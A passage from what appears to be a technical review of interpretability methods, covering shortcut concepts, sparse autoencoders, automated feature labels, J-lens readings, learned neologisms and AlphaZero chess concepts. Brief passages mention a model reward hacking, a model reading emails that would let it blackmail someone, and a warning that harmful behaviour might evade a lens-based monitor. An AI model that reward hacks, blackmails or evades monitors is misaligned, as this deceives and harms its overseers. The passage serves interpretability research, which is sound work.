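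On MNIST-EvenOdd, with test pairs of one even and one odd digit, Soft-PNet recognised 96.4% of the digits. The earlier prototype method with Semantic Loss recognised 85.4%, partly because some of its ten runs ended in shortcuts. A method that searches the valid solutions without prototypes recognised 27.3%. The second test was to classify small sudoku boards as valid or invalid. The method without prototypes classified 75.8% of the boards correctly but recognised only 31.8% of the digits. Soft-PNet recognised 98.6%, about the same as the earlier prototype method, and needed half the training time. On Kand-Logic, the two prototype methods were about equally accurate.

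Galván-López and colleagues call the prototypes the most important part of Soft-PNet. But in their sudoku test, removing the prototypes lowered digit accuracy to 90.0%, while keeping only one candidate solution per board lowered it to 73.0%. They have not yet tested the method on driving scenes, where the earlier method had so little success.

### Models that report their own ambiguity

Engineers who can't remove every shortcut can still try to make the network uncertain about the concepts it may have confused. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) argues that a predictor should give equal probability to all the concept assignments that the data can't tell apart. For a picture of a pedestrian, the car's network would give (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) a probability of one third each. `pedestrian` and `red_light` would then each have a probability of two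 thirds, and the car would still be certain to stop.

Most concept extractors can't express this, because they predict each concept independently. If two concepts each have an independent probability of 2/3, the chance that neither is true is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so the system gives "go" a probability of 11%. Training penalises this error, which pushes at least one concept to certainty even though the data provide no evidence for that choice. Ordinary neurosymbolic predictors therefore tend to assign very high confidence to concepts they have learned incorrectly.

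A method called bears trains several extractors to fit the answers in different ways. One may label every pedestrian as a red light while another labels pedestrians correctly. Both lead to the right decisions, so their average does too, but their disagreement shows which concepts are uncertain. Five to ten extractors were enough in the experiments that Marconato and colleagues review, and the method indicated shortcuts better than other ways of estimating uncertainty. A newer method, NeSyDM, uses a single network that fills in the concepts step by step, so later predictions can depend on earlier ones. It matched or improved on bears in how well its confidence reflected its errors and how well it recognised concepts in unfamiliar data.

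These methods don't correct the concepts, and both require more computation than a single ordinary extractor. But they can reduce the amount of labelling, because people only have to label the concepts and pictures the model is most uncertain about. In experiments with bears, this corrected shortcuts with fewer labels than choosing pictures by an ordinary predictor's uncertainty. Until someone supplies those labels, the ambulance's engineers could make it stop whenever the probability of a pedestrian is above a few percent. It would then also stop at many red lights during emergencies, since the network still can't distinguish pedestrians from red lights.

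## Finding and naming concepts inside trained networks

The methods described so far fix a network's named concepts before or during training. In a network that is already trained, engineers have to find the concepts first and then name them. The usual procedure breaks the network's activation vectors down into features, has a language model write a label for each feature, and tests the labels on new texts. Newer methods skip the breakdown into features and turn an activation vector directly into words.

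### From activation vectors to features

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary of features from recorded activation vectors. Researchers run many texts through a language model and record the activation vector x of one network layer at every token. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes a value for each feature i:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from these values:

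x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ.

Here dᵢ is the feature's direction, which has length 1, and training sets the weights wᵢ, the offsets bᵢ and b, and the directions. It does so by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt vector. The second penalizes every active feature, so most values end up at zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy. Many newer versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest values. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used autoencoders with 65,000 features each, of which about 80 were active at a typical token.

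The dictionary is so large because of superposition. In the earlier example with two units and three concepts, the vector for a person beside an obstacle, (0.5, 0.87), is the sum of the directions for "person" and "obstacle". A dictionary with all three directions can therefore rebuild that vector from two features, each with a value of 1, although neither unit stands for a single concept.

Researchers choose the size of the dictionary but don't supply any concepts. They get a numbered list of features, and each one, such as feature 4,821, is an anonymous symbol until somebody looks at what makes it fire (take a value above zero).

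### Writing a label and scoring it

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the labelling of single units in the small model GPT-2 XL, before sparse autoencoders were common. GPT-4 received text excerpts marked with a unit's activations and wrote a short explanation. Given only this explanation, it then predicted the unit's activation at every token of other excerpts. The explanation scores highly if the predicted activations rise and fall with the true ones, and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the score as a correlation. Only a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 units had explanations that scored at least 0.8. One reason for the low scores is that a unit in superposition responds to several unrelated things, which is why researchers moved on to labelling the features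 of sparse autoencoders.

Predicting a value for every token takes a lot of computation. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) used a test that needs less, called detection, in which a model reads a feature's label and some whole passages, then predicts which passages make the feature fire. *Activation Oracles* applied this test, with GPT-5 mini as the judge, to 20,000 features from each autoencoder. About 15,000 per network layer scored above 80%. The roughly 45,000 labels that passed cost about $1,000 to produce.

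Suppose a language model processes the maintenance reports for the parcel robot's building, and one of its features has the label "something is blocking a corridor". Of 10,000 passages, 200 match the label. The feature fires on 300 passages, including 120 of those that match. The label's precision, the share of matching passages on which the feature fires, is 120/200, or 60%. Its recall, the share of the feature's firings that are on matching passages, is 120/300, or 40%. If the other 180 firings are on passages about wet floors and broken lifts, "reasons to take another route" would be a better label.

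Plain accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it also counts the 9,620 passages that neither match the label nor make the feature fire. The label is therefore correct for 97.4% of the collection, but a label that matched no passages would be correct for about 97%.

Researchers therefore often test labels on similar numbers of active and inactive passages, but this can hide low precision. With 50 random passages of each kind, the corridor label would match about 20 of the active ones and, on average, fewer than one of the inactive ones, so its precision would seem to be about 98%. A label with no false matches can also reach an 80% accuracy threshold on a balanced test even if it misses 40% of the passages on which the feature fires.

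*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a more demanding protocol. It adds harder negatives, which are passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction fires. For the corridor feature, these might be passages about blocked drains. The labelling model receives examples of weak firing as well as the strongest ones, since a label based only on the strongest may be too narrow. A Qwen model and a Mistral model write labels and test each other's, so a label has to be usable by a model that didn't write it.

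A label's good score may not reflect the quality of its wording. In a study of medical search, *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) used a small language model to estimate the probability that a feature fires on a text, given only the feature's label. Labels written by a language model did only slightly better than lists of words that are common in the feature's texts and rare elsewhere. The estimates were badly calibrated, with 76% at or below 0.1, but on average they were higher for texts on which the feature fired more strongly, so they were more useful for ranking texts than for deciding whether the feature fires. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) discusses structural shortcuts in the evaluation data. For instance, if the passages on which the feature fires were usually longer than the others, a scorer could do well without using the label.

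### Changing the feature

A label that predicts every time a feature fires still describes only the feature's inputs. To find out what the feature does, researchers change its value and observe the model's behaviour. They can remove the feature's contribution or replace x with x + αdᵢ, the method Guide Labs used to test the named concepts of Steerling-8B. If the label "something is blocking a corridor" correctly describes the feature's role, raising the feature's value should make the model recommend detours. If the model only uses the word "corridor" more often, the label fits the inputs but is misleading about the effect.

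In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic researchers set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its maximum observed value, and the model then described itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature can affect the output in the way its label suggests, but because the value was so extreme, the result is weaker evidence of the feature's role in ordinary use.

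*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) objects that the usual practice of labelling features with a language model relies on one opaque model to interpret another, and that giving the labelling model more context can make its labels vaguer. The paper instead derives a feature's function from the network's weights. For example, multiplying a feature's direction by the matrix that produces the token scores shows which words the feature makes more likely. Earlier labelling procedures used this calculation only to supplement a language model's description.

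### Features that split, absorb one another or disappear

The autoencoder's loss rewards short descriptions, and the shortest description doesn't always use the concepts a person would choose. If the researchers enlarge the dictionary in the two-unit example, it may gain a fourth feature with the direction (0.5, 0.87). The autoencoder can then represent a person beside an obstacle using one feature with a value of 1 instead of two such features, which halves the penalty. But the "person" feature no longer fires when an obstacle is next to the person, and an engineer who relies on its label won't expect that.

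Larger dictionaries also split features. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues found one feature for text in base64, an encoding that turns data into letters and digits. A larger dictionary for the same network had three, including one that fired mainly on digits. Both descriptions are reasonable, so the number of concepts in a network depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

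Absorption leaves a general feature with arbitrary exceptions. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word. One feature seemed to fire on words beginning with "s" but did not fire on "short". A more specific feature for "short" had absorbed the first-letter information, because training penalizes two active features more than one. In the robot's network, an "obstacle" feature could fail to fire on suitcases for the same reason. A label test would be unlikely to reveal this if its sample contained few suitcases.

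The dictionary also depends on the autoencoder's random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only about 30% of the features appeared in both runs. Autoencoders with the penalty λ Σ fᵢ were more stable across seeds than those that keep the k largest values. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not count as a complete list of the features the model uses.

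Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) replied in a position paper that researchers should aim for consistency, and that much of the instability is avoidable. With suitable design choices, matched features from different runs had an average similarity of 0.80 out of 1. This figure is not directly comparable with the 30%, since an average can be high even if many features have no close match.

Feature 4,821 therefore has a stable identity only within one dictionary. The robot's engineers can let the planner refer to it if they keep both the network and the autoencoder fixed. If they retrain the autoencoder, they have to match the features again, even if the network hasn't changed.

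### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high label score shows that a network has learned a concept. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, they trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. Automatic labels for these features scored about as well as labels for features of trained transformers.

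A random network gives the word "corridor" similar vectors in different sentences, so a feature can fire on that word, and the label "the word corridor" will almost perfectly predict when it fires. The network merely preserves a pattern that is already in the text. A good score therefore shows that a feature tracks something describable, but not that training created the feature or that the network uses it.

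Despite this result, trained networks may still contain other kinds of features. Features for abstract topics, which fire on many different words, are harder to explain in this way. The researchers recommended using random networks as a routine control and measuring how abstract the features are. Tests that change a feature's value also help, because a random network has no sensible behaviour for them to change.

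### Comparisons with simpler methods

If engineers already know which concept they want to detect, they can label some texts and train a linear classifier, or probe, on the activation vectors. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on autoencoder features with ordinary probes across 113 datasets. They chose conditions in which autoencoder features might help, such as few labels, many wrong labels or test data from a different source. Probes on these features did better on some datasets, but adding them to ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. A Google DeepMind team also found that ordinary probes were better at detecting harmful requests, and in 2025 it made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

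*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also tested steering, which means changing activations to bring a concept into a model's output. A written instruction in the prompt worked best, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. One of the best methods for detecting a concept was to take the average activation vector of texts that contain it and subtract the average for texts that don't.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that earlier steering tests had often used the wrong features. Some features respond to a concept in the input but barely affect the output. Selecting features by their effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold and made it competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples.

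Another defence of sparse autoencoders is that they can find concepts nobody has thought of, which probes cannot. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* cites work by Movva and colleagues (2025), who used features to generate hypotheses about data. One feature, "mentions being surprised or shocked", was associated with higher engagement with news articles, and another, for food safety issues, with lower restaurant ratings. The detector paper uses features to find linguistic signs of machine-written text. If another training run would give a different dictionary, that matters much more when a planner will rely on the features. It matters little for the uses described here, because researchers can check each hypothesis directly on the texts.

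### Training a model to describe activations

Even a well-labelled dictionary leaves a researcher with a long list of active features for every token. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) criticizes such tools because "they don't speak for themselves". Several methods have a language model write the interpretation directly.

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, insert an activation vector into a prompt and let the model describe it. This takes little preparation, but the description may reflect what usually appears in such a prompt more than what is in the vector. LatentQA (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) instead trains the describing model on activation vectors paired with questions and answers about the text or instructions that produced them. A vector might come from a model told to talk like a pirate, and the question might be how the model will speak. Here, a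 representation counts as describable if the trained model answers correctly.

*Activation Oracles* trained such models on a wider range of tasks. In a preliminary experiment, it added yes-or-no questions about the 45,000 labelled autoencoder features to the training data. The oracle became much better at describing features but did no better than GPT-5 mini, which had labelled them from example texts. Results on the paper's main auditing tests hardly improved and sometimes got slightly worse. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) also explains autoencoder features by putting representations into words.

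In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together as a natural language autoencoder. One turns an activation vector into text, and the other turns the text back into a vector. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt vector is close to the original, so it doesn't need questions with known answers. The researchers report that the texts read like plausible interpretations and became more informative during training.

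But accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the description is true. Like the car's network that swapped pedestrians and red lights, the two language models could give some words meanings that only they share. Their earlier training on ordinary language makes a complete swap unlikely, but a description may still include invented details that the second model has learned to use or ignore.

### Words that a model is ready to say

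Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, don't train a describing model. They consider a representation verbalisable if it makes the model more likely to say a certain word, now or later, on average across many contexts. To measure this, they compute

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t

over 1,000 texts, all positions t in them, and all positions t′ from t onwards. The derivative gives the effect of a small change in one network layer's vector h on the vectors in the final layer. A further matrix, W_U, turns a final vector into a score for every token. Each row of W_U J is therefore a direction in the original layer that belongs to one token. The researchers call these directions J-lens vectors.

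Suppose a network layer's activation h consists of two numbers, and the J-lens vectors are (0.8, −0.2) for "box" and (0.1, 0.9) for "wet". If h = (3, 1), the inner products are 2.2 for "box" and 1.2 for "wet", so "box" ranks first. The full method also normalises the vector, which doesn't affect this ranking. Averaging over contexts matters because a vector may lead to a word in one sentence only because of the question asked there. The average keeps the general tendency to produce the word.

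To answer one prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 must give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" ranks high in the model's middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activation and left everything else unchanged, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with such a hidden intermediate step, these swaps produced the answer for the new concept in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

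A model can also use a single concept vector in several operations. Replacing "France" with "China" in the activations changed the answers to questions about the capital, the language and the continent. The swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries, but in none of 48 with number words unless the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or in directions that don't match their tokens.

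### How much of a model is verbalisable

About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once in the middle layers. Sums of these vectors explain at most 10% of the variance of the activations beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. Gurnee and colleagues also found that at most about 15% of the sparse autoencoder features in any layer pointed mainly towards a few J-lens vectors, not counting features that simply trigger the next word.

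The verbalisable component of a concept's vector is small but has a disproportionate effect on what the model reports. The researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. They split each concept's vector into a verbalisable component, which accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. When they swapped one item's verbalisable component for another's, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the remainders instead, scaled to the same size, this happened in 5% of trials.

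The method partly guarantees this contrast, because it selects directions for their effect on words. The questions with a hidden intermediate step are better evidence, because the swapped concept is not the answer. On these questions, swapping the verbalisable components changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainders did so in 28%. The second figure fell to 6% when the researchers also kept the verbalisable part of the activations from changing in later layers, so most of the remainder's effect passed through the verbalisable part.

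The model also uses the other 90% or so. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed a French sentence in the middle. In another test, the model continued a text with lines of about 46 characters and broke the lines in the right place, although numbers appeared among the top J-lens words only when a question required the length. Swapping the forties for the sixties then changed the answer from 46 to 65, but did not change where the model broke the lines.

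The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero. Performance hardly fell on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a text. Summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the unmodified Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics fell much less when the model could write out its steps. The verbalisable part thus seems to carry intermediate results that the model has to use flexibly, while much routine language processing does not need it.

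Many of the features outside the verbalisable part concern syntax and bookkeeping. One fires on the loop variable of a program that counts down, and another on the first digit of a page range in a citation. People can label these features clearly, although the model shows no tendency to produce the corresponding words. Whether people can name a concept is therefore a separate question from whether the network can verbalise it.

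The figure of 10% is also specific to this method, which covers only concepts that a single token can express. Many concepts need several tokens, and the researchers cannot make sense of some readings. The lens shows almost nothing in roughly the first third of the network, and it is unclear whether this reflects the model or a failure of the lens. Gurnee and colleagues warn against relying on the lens alone to monitor a model, because a well-practised harmful behaviour might run without passing through the verbalisable part.

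One test compared the J-lens with natural language autoencoders by having an automated investigator use each to assess 18 claims about a model's internal states. The J-lens did about as well in four of six cases. In a case of reward hacking, in which the model tried to earn a reward by the wrong means, the J-lens scored 4.5 out of 10 and the autoencoders scored 10. But the autoencoders had an advantage because the correct answers came from the study that introduced them.

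### Concepts longer than one token

When a model reads emails that would allow it to blackmail someone, the J-lens shows only the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues proposed two extensions. Their template lens covers about 12,700 words. For each word, Claude writes passages that lead up to it, and the activations just before the word provide its direction. The oracle lens trains one model to propose phrases and another to convert them into directions. For the same emails, it produced phrases such as "expose his affair and". With Haiku 4.5, ten such phrases explained an average of 31% of the variance after whitening, which gives all directions equal weight. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 10%, but it suggests that single words miss some verbalisable content.

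Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, tried to avoid both the fixed list and the compute-heavy training with a method called Concept Lens. Suppose the prompt asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, so the model has to infer "black hole" before it can answer "event horizon". In the first of the method's two steps, the J-lens finds the fragment "black", and the model uses the original prompt to complete it into candidate concepts.

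In the second step, the method places each candidate in a fixed text, followed by an unrelated sentence about the capital of France. It records the activations during that sentence and subtracts their usual values, which leaves a vector for the candidate. A candidate scores well if its vector and the original activation shift the final layer's activations in similar directions. The score doesn't depend on how likely the model was to propose the candidate.

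The researchers tested five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on 2,400 prompts. The table shows averages over the models, in per cent. A success at any middle layer counts. The R-lens is a variant of the J-lens that works better in early layers.

| | Right concept among candidates | Right concept in top ten | Top ten if researchers add the right concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 43.5 | 36.6 | 89.0 |
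| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7 | 54.5 | 89.9 |
| Template lens | 25.7 | 21.7 | 74.0 |

Much of Concept Lens's advantage over the template lens comes from finding more of the right concepts as candidates. The template lens's list of 38,400 concepts included only about a quarter of them. Concept Lens also ranked the right concept higher when it was among every method's candidates. But its first step uses the prompt, so a candidate may come from the model's interpretation of the clues rather than from the activation being studied. To test for this, Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and replaced the activation with one from a matching prompt. The ranking shifted towards the other prompt's concept.

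They also swapped concepts inside the models. Depending on the model and lens, the answer for the new concept reached the top ten in 27.6% to 60.9% of trials, compared with 1.7% to 4.8% for random directions. In 15.7% to 59.4% of trials, the old answer also dropped out of the top ten. With the template lens, this happened in at most 9.8% of trials. These criteria are more lenient than those of Gurnee and colleagues, who usually required the new answer to rank first.

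Such readings can reveal differences that don't appear in the output. Given two versions of a puzzle, one consistent and one contradictory, a Llama model answered "Noor is the youngest" both times. Concept Lens ranked "contradiction between the statements" highly for the contradictory version and "youngest person" highly for the consistent one. If the parcel robot's planner contained a language model, an engineer could use a reading like this to check whether the model had detected a conflict between two reports about a corridor.

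Gong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows for certain which concepts a model represents on the way to an answer. A person may need "black hole" to solve the prompt when the model doesn't, so if the concept is missing, the lens may have failed or the model may have taken another route. For a controlled test, they split 500 single-token words into two pieces, such as "air" and "port" for "airport", and derived a vector from the pieces. The derived vector's closest match was the whole word's own J-lens vector in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases. This is good evidence that the second step preserves the meaning of familiar words. It doesn't extend to concepts without an established word or phrase, because the first step doesn't produce a suitable candidate for them.

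## New words for concepts that have none

Some concepts in a network may have no established word or phrase, so a method that searches existing vocabulary for a name will at best find an approximation. The alternative is to coin a word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and AI systems need new shared words, or neologisms, to communicate. For a language model, a neologism is a new vocabulary entry that stands for such a concept.

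### The case for new words and the case against

The argument starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. Some concepts exist only in people, some exist only in machines, and those that both seem to have probably differ on close inspection. A likely example of a machine concept is the idea behind the program AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol. The move surprised experts, and nobody has yet worked out the general idea behind it.

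Hewitt and colleagues expect new words to help in several ways. Words that people keep using have a practical level of detail, between a list of every number in a network, which is too detailed to discuss, and "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material", which is too vague to predict a move. New words can also be combined with old ones, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse". Finally, researchers who use a new word are less likely to assume that a machine's concept matches their own. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a unit whose activation correlated with how positive a text was, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". A label such as sentiment_M, with M for machine, would remind readers that the unit may respond to something else. The token `c_17` had the same advantage over `obstacle` as a name for the robot's detector, which also responded to shadows.

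One objection to coining new words is that existing words are enough. People often learn something new from a longer description, and it is hard to see how anyone could understand a concept that nobody can describe. Hewitt and colleagues concede that a description may exist for any concept, but it could be long and cumbersome. Without the word "house", for example, we would have to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one.

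This reply only shows that new words save time. If a concept has a workable description, anyone can learn it that way, and the new word is an abbreviation. The claim in the paper's title is stronger because it requires concepts that people or machines can learn from examples but not from any description of reasonable length.

### Training a new word

A language model uses a table to look up a vector, or embedding, for each input token. Neologism learning adds one token and its embedding to the table, freezes the rest of the model, and trains only the new embedding, which in Mistral 7B, for example, consists of 4,096 numbers. The model behaves exactly as before on any text that doesn't contain the new token.

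Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, tested it separately on Mistral 7B. Each training example contains a question followed by a request such as "Give me a ~short answer", where `~short` is the new token. It also contains a chosen response that shows the concept and a rejected one that doesn't. Let a be the logarithm of the factor by which training has raised the probability of the chosen response, and b the same for the rejected response. The loss is

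−log σ(β(a − b)) − log σ(βa),

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, which Park and colleagues set to 0.2. Before training, a and b are both 0 and the loss is 1.39. If a rises to 5 and b falls to −5, the loss drops to 0.44. The first term rewards the model for favouring the chosen response over the rejected one. The second makes sure that the chosen response also becomes more likely in itself.

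Hewitt and colleagues trained words for seven simple concepts, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers. A stronger language model wrote the chosen responses by following an English instruction for each concept. Every word had 2,100 training instances, based on 700 questions, and the researchers tested it on 100 other questions. They measured how much of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training data the word closed:

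(score with the word − usual score) / (training data score − usual score).

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the single-sentence concept averaged 1.2. A word that brought Gemma's average down to about 22 would therefore have closed half the gap.

### Asking the model what the word means

The training examples never defined the new word, but Gemma could often describe its meaning after training. The researchers asked the model for synonyms and asked it twelve open questions, such as what kind of answers the word refers to. Gemini-2.5-Flash then condensed the answers into a single instruction.

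Such a description could be made up, so Hewitt and colleagues checked it with a plug-in test. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the synonym or the long description and measured how much of the gap the replacement closed.

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
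| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The new word's lead over the long description comes almost entirely from one concept, using "like" often. Without that concept, the descriptions average 92% and the new words 90%. Park and colleagues found something similar on Mistral. Their new word for answers under 50 words closed 95.5% of the gap, and a plain English instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to schoolchildren, the instruction closed 85.7% and the new word 69.2%. These results support the objection that existing words are enough, but the test favours existing words because every concept started out as an English instruction.

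Hewitt and colleagues also tried a concept with no everyday name: answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. When asked for this concept alone, Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with a new word and 28% with five examples in the prompt. This is the study's best evidence for new words, but the new word was trained on far more than five examples, and the comparison did not include a written description. Stronger models may need less training to learn a word. With ten examples of a concept in the prompt, Gemma closed 46% of the gap on average over five of the simple concepts, while Gemini-2.5-Flash closed 96%.

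The new words worked only partly when combined. Words that Gemma had learned in a single sentence pattern closed 101% of the gap in that pattern, 75% in a wider set of wordings, and 52% when a request contained two of them. Training with 16 patterns, and for about ten times as many steps, raised the result to 96% in the wider set of wordings and 76% for requests with two words. When Park and colleagues used both of their words in one request, the answers stayed fairly short, but the word for schoolchildren's answers closed only 23.4% of the gap.

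The plug-in test measures a description's effect, which may not reflect its accuracy. The training responses for "wrong answers" contained factual errors or other serious flaws, but the long description asks for incomplete sentences, randomly selected words or a random string of characters. The description still closed 127% of the gap, presumably because the language model that judged the answers counted nonsense as wrong. An engineer who read this description would expect gibberish and might miss a fluent answer that contained a false date.

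### A synonym that only machines use

Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the new word it had learned for single-sentence answers, and the list included "lack". When they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing 65% of the gap to a single sentence. The same request cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4, although that model had never been trained on the new word. The researchers call such a word a machine-only synonym because it produces the intended behaviour in models, although people would not connect it with the concept.

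Odd requests don't always shorten Gemma's answers. "Record", another synonym Gemma generated, left the average at 42.8 sentences. A similar comparison on Gemini would show how much of its drop was due to "lack" in particular. Both models come from Google and may have learned the association from similar data, so a model from another company might not respond the same way. Gemma's explanation, that the new word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", was no help.

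The new token itself would not have worked in Gemini, because its meaning depends on an embedding that only Gemma has. Gemini would have to learn its own embedding from the same examples, or engineers would need an adapter. "Lack" is already in both vocabularies, so it can pass between the models as ordinary text.

This use of "lack" is risky in a log that people read. Suppose the language model in the parcel robot's planner has picked it up and sends another model a request for "a lack report on the east corridor". The second model replies with one sentence, as intended, but a technician who reads the request will probably think a report is missing. An invented word such as `~short_7` would work with fewer models, but the technician would at least know to look it up.

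### Teaching chess concepts without naming them

People can also learn a machine's concept from examples alone. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025; preprint 2023) tested this with four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any person.

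To choose a move, AlphaZero uses a neural network and a search through possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected. They looked for a vector v that was as sparse as possible and satisfied

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ₜ is the network's activation vector on the preferred line and z⁻ₜ the one on a rejected line. Suppose the activations are (2, 1) and then (3, 1) on the preferred line, and (1, 1) and then (1, 2) on the rejected one. The vector v = (1, 0) gives 2 and 3 for the first line and 1 and 1 for the second, so it meets the condition with a single non-zero component. If the condition holds with the inequality reversed, the vector stands for something that AlphaZero's plan avoids.

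This produces many candidates, some of them familiar and some that fit only one position. Schut and colleagues filtered them in two steps:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. A useful concept had to improve its play more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
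- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions of the network's activations, first on AlphaZero's games and then on games between grandmasters. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with about four positions per concept in each test. They first looked for the best move without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same positions, and finally solved new positions based on the same concepts. They never saw a label for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

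| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 correct answers (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 positions per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for any set of whole-number results with this pattern. The gain is still more than twice that, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

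Besides chance, there are other possible explanations for the improvement. The second set of positions may have been easier, although the researchers divided the positions at random, or the grandmasters may have just learned to look for strange moves. The researchers ruled out general improvement in the earlier version of AlphaZero by training it on random positions as a comparison. A second group of grandmasters who studied solutions to unrelated positions would have provided the same control, but few players of this strength are available. Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept.

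The concepts proved hard to put into words. In one position, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further to attack, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move left a weakness that later made a queen sacrifice worthwhile. In another position for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice. The researchers acknowledge that it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept still improved from none of four to two of four, so examples can apparently teach something of a concept that even the researchers struggle to describe. But two grandmasters discussing it would have to call it "the idea in those four positions", and a short name would help them even if it didn't explain the concept.

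### Agreeing on names through interaction

In the methods so far, researchers choose which concept to name and what to call it. Agents can also settle on names among themselves. *Lexical Consensus* (2026) recounts how Luc Steels and colleagues developed language games for artificial agents from 1995 on. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes a minimal naming game. Two randomly chosen agents meet, and the speaker sends a word from its list for an object, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer's list contains the word, both agents delete all their other words for the object. If not, the hearer adds the word to its list.

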